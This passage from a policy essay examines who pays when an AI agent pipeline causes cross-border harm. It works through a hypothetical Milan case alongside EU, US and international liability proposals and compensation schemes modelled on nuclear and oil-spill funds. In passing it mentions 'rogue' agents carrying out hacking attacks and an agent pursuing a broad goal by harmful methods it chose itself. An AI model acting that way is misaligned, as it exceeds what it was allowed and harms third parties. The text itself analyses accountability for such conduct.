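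The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already lets the Milan customers sue the Irish firm without the Singapore log, but it doesn't help the Brazilian supplier. If Brazilian law contained the presumption, the supplier could also have sued without the log. The Irish firm would have had to get the log itself, which seems fair because its orchestrator chose the specialist agent. But if the log showed that the specialist agent had made the mistake, the presumption might no longer apply, leaving the supplier with a claim against a firm that can't pay. The presumption therefore works best with joint and several liability, which keeps the Irish firm liable even after it proves that someone else was also at fault.

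Small firms may object to the cost of requiring these logs. Protecting customers' confidential data in the logs costs far more than storing them. A task of 10 million tokens produces about 40 megabytes of text, which costs less than a cent to keep for six months at ordinary cloud prices. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by requiring full records only for handoffs that can delete data, spend money or change a contract.

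Developers of open-weight models object instead that they can't make people who download a model keep logs. The duty to keep logs should fall on whoever runs the model. Some operators would ignore it, but the law could forbid orchestrators to pass risky tasks to agents that lack a verified identity. A European rule of this kind would bind the Irish firm directly and give the Singapore firm a commercial reason to comply.

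### Stricter liability in the United States

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks prefer lawsuits to new AI rules. Eastland adds that few precedents establish how careful developers must be.

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil's earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out the economic argument most fully and recommends strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI activities, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been much worse.

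The argument for punitive damages is that bankruptcy limits what a company would pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company expects to pay only $1 million because it can't lose more than it owns. Courts could add the missing $99 million to judgments for smaller accidents that arise from the same weakness. If there were ten such judgments a year, each would include an extra $9.9 million.

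But nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that precisely. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual loss. An extra $9.9 million for an accident that cost $100,000 would be 99 times the loss. Collecting the money abroad would be difficult too, because Article 10 of the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages.

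Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, has argued that a patchwork of state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress should suspend state AI regulation. Weil replies in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that this would remove emerging forms of accountability and put nothing in their place. Other scholars see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), because liability directly addresses the core problem that companies impose risks on other people without paying for them. Liability can largely deal with losses like those in Milan, since a court can put a figure on them and a solvent firm can pay. But compensation is a poor substitute for prevention if an accident could kill thousands of people.

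The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would let American states impose joint and several liability along a frontier model's value chain. The bill would treat the model's developer as a manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model. The group's second model bill would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. The group argues that victims can't prove defects hidden inside a laboratory, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto small firms that can't fix the model. The point about contracts is a good answer to Frazier, because weak liability for developers can hurt small businesses too.

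#### A stand-in for a developer abroad

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, contains the most useful American idea for a cross-border pipeline. Hawley argued that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and should be able to sue AI companies in the same way (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

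Under section 302, a deployer can be liable in the developer's place if the court has no power over the developer or the developer is insolvent. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer. The court must dismiss the claim against the deployer if the developer is before the court and able to pay, unless the deployer modified or misused the system. Before offering a system in the United States, foreign developers would also have to appoint someone there to receive court papers.

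The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which would include both the Irish and Singapore firms. Under a similar law in Italy, the Milan company could have been liable for the Singapore firm's defective agent. It was already liable under its contracts, so the rule would matter more to victims who had no contract with the deployer. One argument for the rule is that a deployer can choose a supplier with assets and insurance, while the victim cannot. A small deployer might still object to paying for a foreign firm's mistake, and this objection is stronger when an orchestrator chose the supplier without asking.

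The text needs work. It counts financial injury as harm but lets only attorneys general and individuals sue, so a company like the Brazilian supplier might have no claim. It also makes developers and deployers "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that each caused, although joint and several liability normally covers the whole loss. Another provision would make unreasonable liability limits in developers' contracts unenforceable, which could apply to many of the caps in standard AI terms.

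A developer would escape strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, but only if it had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. Open-weight developers whose licences allow modification could not use this defence, because they have both authorised and anticipated such changes. Claimants would still have to prove that the original model was defective. Lawmakers could make the defence clearer by protecting developers from liability for harm that results when others deliberately remove a model's safeguards.

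#### Bills before Congress

Several newer proposals respond to the recent attacks by AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's support for new AI regulation as at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House. Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service) would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

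The SAFE AI Act is one of three broader proposals that would regulate the developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the act on 19 November. It includes incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

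Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thinks Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) could become the first comprehensive American framework for overseeing frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. According to Transformer, all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

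| Proposal | Main rule | Status in early December 2026 | Gap it would help to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability, with the deployer standing in for an unreachable developer | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Duty and reach |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Introduced in the Senate | Duty |
| CLAIM Act | Easier claims by third parties against developers | Discussion draft in the House | Duty |
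| SAFE AI Act | Incident reports, evaluators inside companies, liability to third parties | Discussion draft in the House | Duty, and some proof |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Senate proposal, not law | None directly, as it aims to prevent harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | House bill, since revised | Some proof |

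Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The case for approval before release is strongest for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw them once they're published. But evaluations can be expensive for a small laboratory, and American regulators couldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model abroad by refusing approval. Regulators could reduce the expense by paying for the tests or exempting weaker models, but they can't do much about publication abroad without an international agreement.

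The proposals also differ on whether federal law should override state AI laws. All three frontier bills would let states keep stronger protections, which means more rules for small developers to follow. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September instead combined a duty of care for AI firms with a clause overriding state AI laws. A single national rule would be cheaper to follow, but victims could lose state protections such as California's AB 316.

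### Treating a group of agents as one legal entity

Courts hold a company liable as a single legal entity, without first having to decide which employee was responsible for what. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar structure for groups of AI agents. The proposal is part of a larger plan for future supervised markets where agents trade with one another.

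This could solve much of the problem of proof. The Milan victims would sue the group, and its members would argue later about who had misread the list. But unlike a company, which has an address, directors and money, the group in the Milan case existed for one task and owned nothing. Firms might use such groups to limit their liability, much as some companies put risky work into a subsidiary with few assets.

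Tomašev and colleagues offer a partial answer, in which insurers could keep agents without sufficient controls out of the market by refusing to cover them, and could charge higher premiums for riskier agents. They also propose lighter disclosure rules for smaller firms. An organised marketplace could implement these proposals by registering the group, holding its insurance policy and accepting court papers. But no one is in a position to register a group of agents that meet on the open internet. The idea would pose little risk to open-weight developers as long as publishing a model didn't make them members of every group that used it.

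### When a state is responsible for a firm's agent

Victims who can't collect from a foreign firm might ask their own government to claim against the firm's home state. They would have to show that the state itself breached international law, since a state isn't responsible for a company just because the company is based there.

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the main rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as a ministry or army, even if they exceed their instructions. It is also responsible for a private firm's acts if the firm exercises governmental powers under the state's law, if the firm acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the state later adopts the acts as its own.

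A government's control over what others do is hard to prove. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had funded, trained and supplied the contra rebels, but held that this didn't make it responsible for their abuses. Responsibility would have required effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By the same reasoning, funding an AI laboratory doesn't make a government responsible for everything the laboratory's agents do. Responsibility is harder to decide when a ministry gives a contractor's agent a broad goal and lets it choose the methods. The ministry could say that it never ordered the particular attack, while the victim's government could answer that releasing the agent amounted to ordering it. The second argument seems stronger if the ministry knew what such agents tend to do.

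A state can also be responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from its territory, though it doesn't have to prevent every accident. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the same court held Albania responsible for not warning British warships about mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about them. The court ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, but the two countries didn't settle the debt until the 1990s. Governments still disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace, and a 2015 report by a UN expert group included it only as a voluntary norm.

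The Commission also wrote articles in 2001 on preventing transboundary harm from lawful but hazardous activities. Under these articles, states should require authorisation for such activities, assess the risks and notify countries that could be harmed. The articles cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. They might apply to an agent that shut down a foreign power station, but they would not apply to cancelled orders.

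In 2006, the Commission added principles on who should pay for such harm. States should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation by making the operator liable without proof of fault and requiring it to have insurance or other financial security. If that isn't enough, states should make additional funds available. These principles would help with both duty and reach, but they aren't binding.

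In the Milan case, Singapore's government neither directed the firm nor knew about the risk, so Italy and Brazil would have no good claim against Singapore. Even if they had one, the victims would normally have to try Singapore's courts first, and their own governments could decide not to pursue the matter.

### How other industries guarantee payment

Some industries have agreed in advance who will pay for an accident. They usually channel liability to one party, which means victims claim from that party even if others contributed to the accident. Insurance or a fund then makes sure there is money to pay the claims.

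| Scheme | Who pays first | What stands behind it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents (Paris and Brussels conventions) | The plant's operator, through insurance of at least €700 million | €500 million from the plant's home country, then €300 million from member states jointly | €1.5 billion, though countries may provide more |
| Oil spills from tankers (1992 conventions) | The shipowner, through compulsory insurance | A fund that companies receiving oil by sea pay for | About €240 million, or about €880 million in countries with a supplementary fund |
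| Damage on Earth from space objects (1972 convention) | The state that launched the object | The state's own budget | None |

Nuclear operators are liable without proof of fault, and victims sue in the country where the accident happened. Tran notes that property claims under the Paris Convention generally expire after ten years, while newer rules allow thirty for personal injury. The compensation limits can be far too low. Japan handled the 2011 Fukushima accident under its own law, and compensation has exceeded 10 trillion yen, dozens of times the €1.5 billion available under the European scheme. Victims outside a scheme may get nothing. The Soviet Union, which belonged to no nuclear liability convention in 1986, paid no compensation to neighbouring countries after Chernobyl.

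The oil funds are more relevant to the Brazilian supplier because they pay some purely financial losses. A fisherman can claim for lost income even if the oil never touched his boat. But total compensation is capped. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the limit was €171.5 million, and Spanish courts later put the losses at about €1.6 billion.

The Space Liability Convention sets no limit on compensation, but payment depends on negotiation between governments. In January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris from its reactor. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Canada recovered about a fifth of its costs after three years, although it was clear whose satellite had caused the damage.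 A claims commission can decide a dispute under the convention, but its decision binds the two states only if they agreed to that beforehand.

### Whether AI could have a similar scheme

Tran concludes that a workable system for AI will probably combine strict liability, compensation funds, liability channelled to chosen parties and international risk-sharing. Tran doesn't propose a particular institution, because the political barriers are too great, and acknowledges the weaknesses of the comparison. Tran also cites a *Financial Times* report from November 2025 in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for compulsory nuclear-style insurance.

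Unlike a nuclear plant, which a licensed operator controls, an agent's pipeline may have no single operator. The International Law Commission's 2006 principles define the operator as whoever commands or controls the activity when the accident happens. In Milan, the deployer controlled the permissions, the Irish firm the orchestrator, and the Singapore firm the agent that misread the list. Tran doubts whether finding the right party is feasible in such a fragmented industry, and warns that small firms, especially in poorer countries, couldn't carry the liability. When countries negotiated the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected to channelling liability to the operator because it lets other negligent parties escape liability.

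There is also no agreed measure of damage. Countries would first have to define an "AI incident". Tran's examples of possible harm include algorithmic bias and cultural erosion, and no claims office could put a consistent price on these. A narrower scheme could work for losses such as the Brazilian supplier's lost sales, which it can document, and lost personal files, for which a fund could set fixed amounts.

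A further objection concerns the use of public money. International schemes compensated people injured by Covid-19 vaccines without requiring proof of fault, and governments could justify this because vaccination protects everyone. Tran points out that private companies develop most AI for profit, so a state-backed fund could leave the public to cover the losses while shareholders keep the gains. Using a levy on the industry to pay for the fund would largely resolve this objection.

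Motor insurance may be a better model than nuclear liability for ordinary accidents. It covers millions of small operators, and many countries have a fund for victims of uninsured drivers. Under Europe's Green Card system, someone injured by a foreign-registered car can claim through a bureau in their own country, which recovers the money from the driver's insurer. A similar bureau for agents would have spared the Milan victims from having to collect in Singapore.

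Suppose that one in 10,000 businesses using agents had an accident like Milan's each year, and that €1.5 million of each loss went unpaid. A fund could cover it with a yearly levy of:

€1,500,000 ÷ 10,000 = €150 per business

That is 0.25 per cent of the €60,000 a year that a business spends on its agent at €5,000 a month. Nobody knows the real accident rate, so these figures are illustrative. The bigger difficulty is that agents share models, so one fault can cause many accidents at once, whereas drivers mostly crash one at a time. If a faulty update caused the same accident at 1,000 of the 10,000 businesses, the fund would owe €1.5 billion.

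Under the American nuclear scheme, if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute afterwards, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The largest AI developers could agree to do the same, which would give them a reason to monitor one another's safety. Small firms and non-commercial open-weight developers could be exempt from these contributions. The countries where the largest developers are based would still have to agree, and Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make that difficult.

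### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the closest thing to a binding international treaty on AI. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed it. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe members, and was not yet in force at the end of 2025.

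The convention requires countries to provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights, and to make sure that people get enough information to use them. If a public authority's agent wrongly denied someone benefits, these requirements could strengthen both the duty owed to that person and their ability to prove a claim. But governments can choose how to apply the convention's principles to private companies, and they don't have to apply it to national security. It doesn't create a compensation fund or an international court for victims. Its remedies also wouldn't normally cover a cancelled purchase order, because that isn't a human rights violation.

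The British government has proposed a broader but less binding agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill.

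The commitment on incidents could be useful if governments agreed on what firms must report, how quickly, and whether foreign victims could see the reports. The announcement doesn't cover compensation or the enforcement of judgments, and G20 declarations aren't legally binding. Singapore and Malaysia, where the Milan case's specialist agent and its computers were based, aren't G20 members, so Britain would have to invite them separately.
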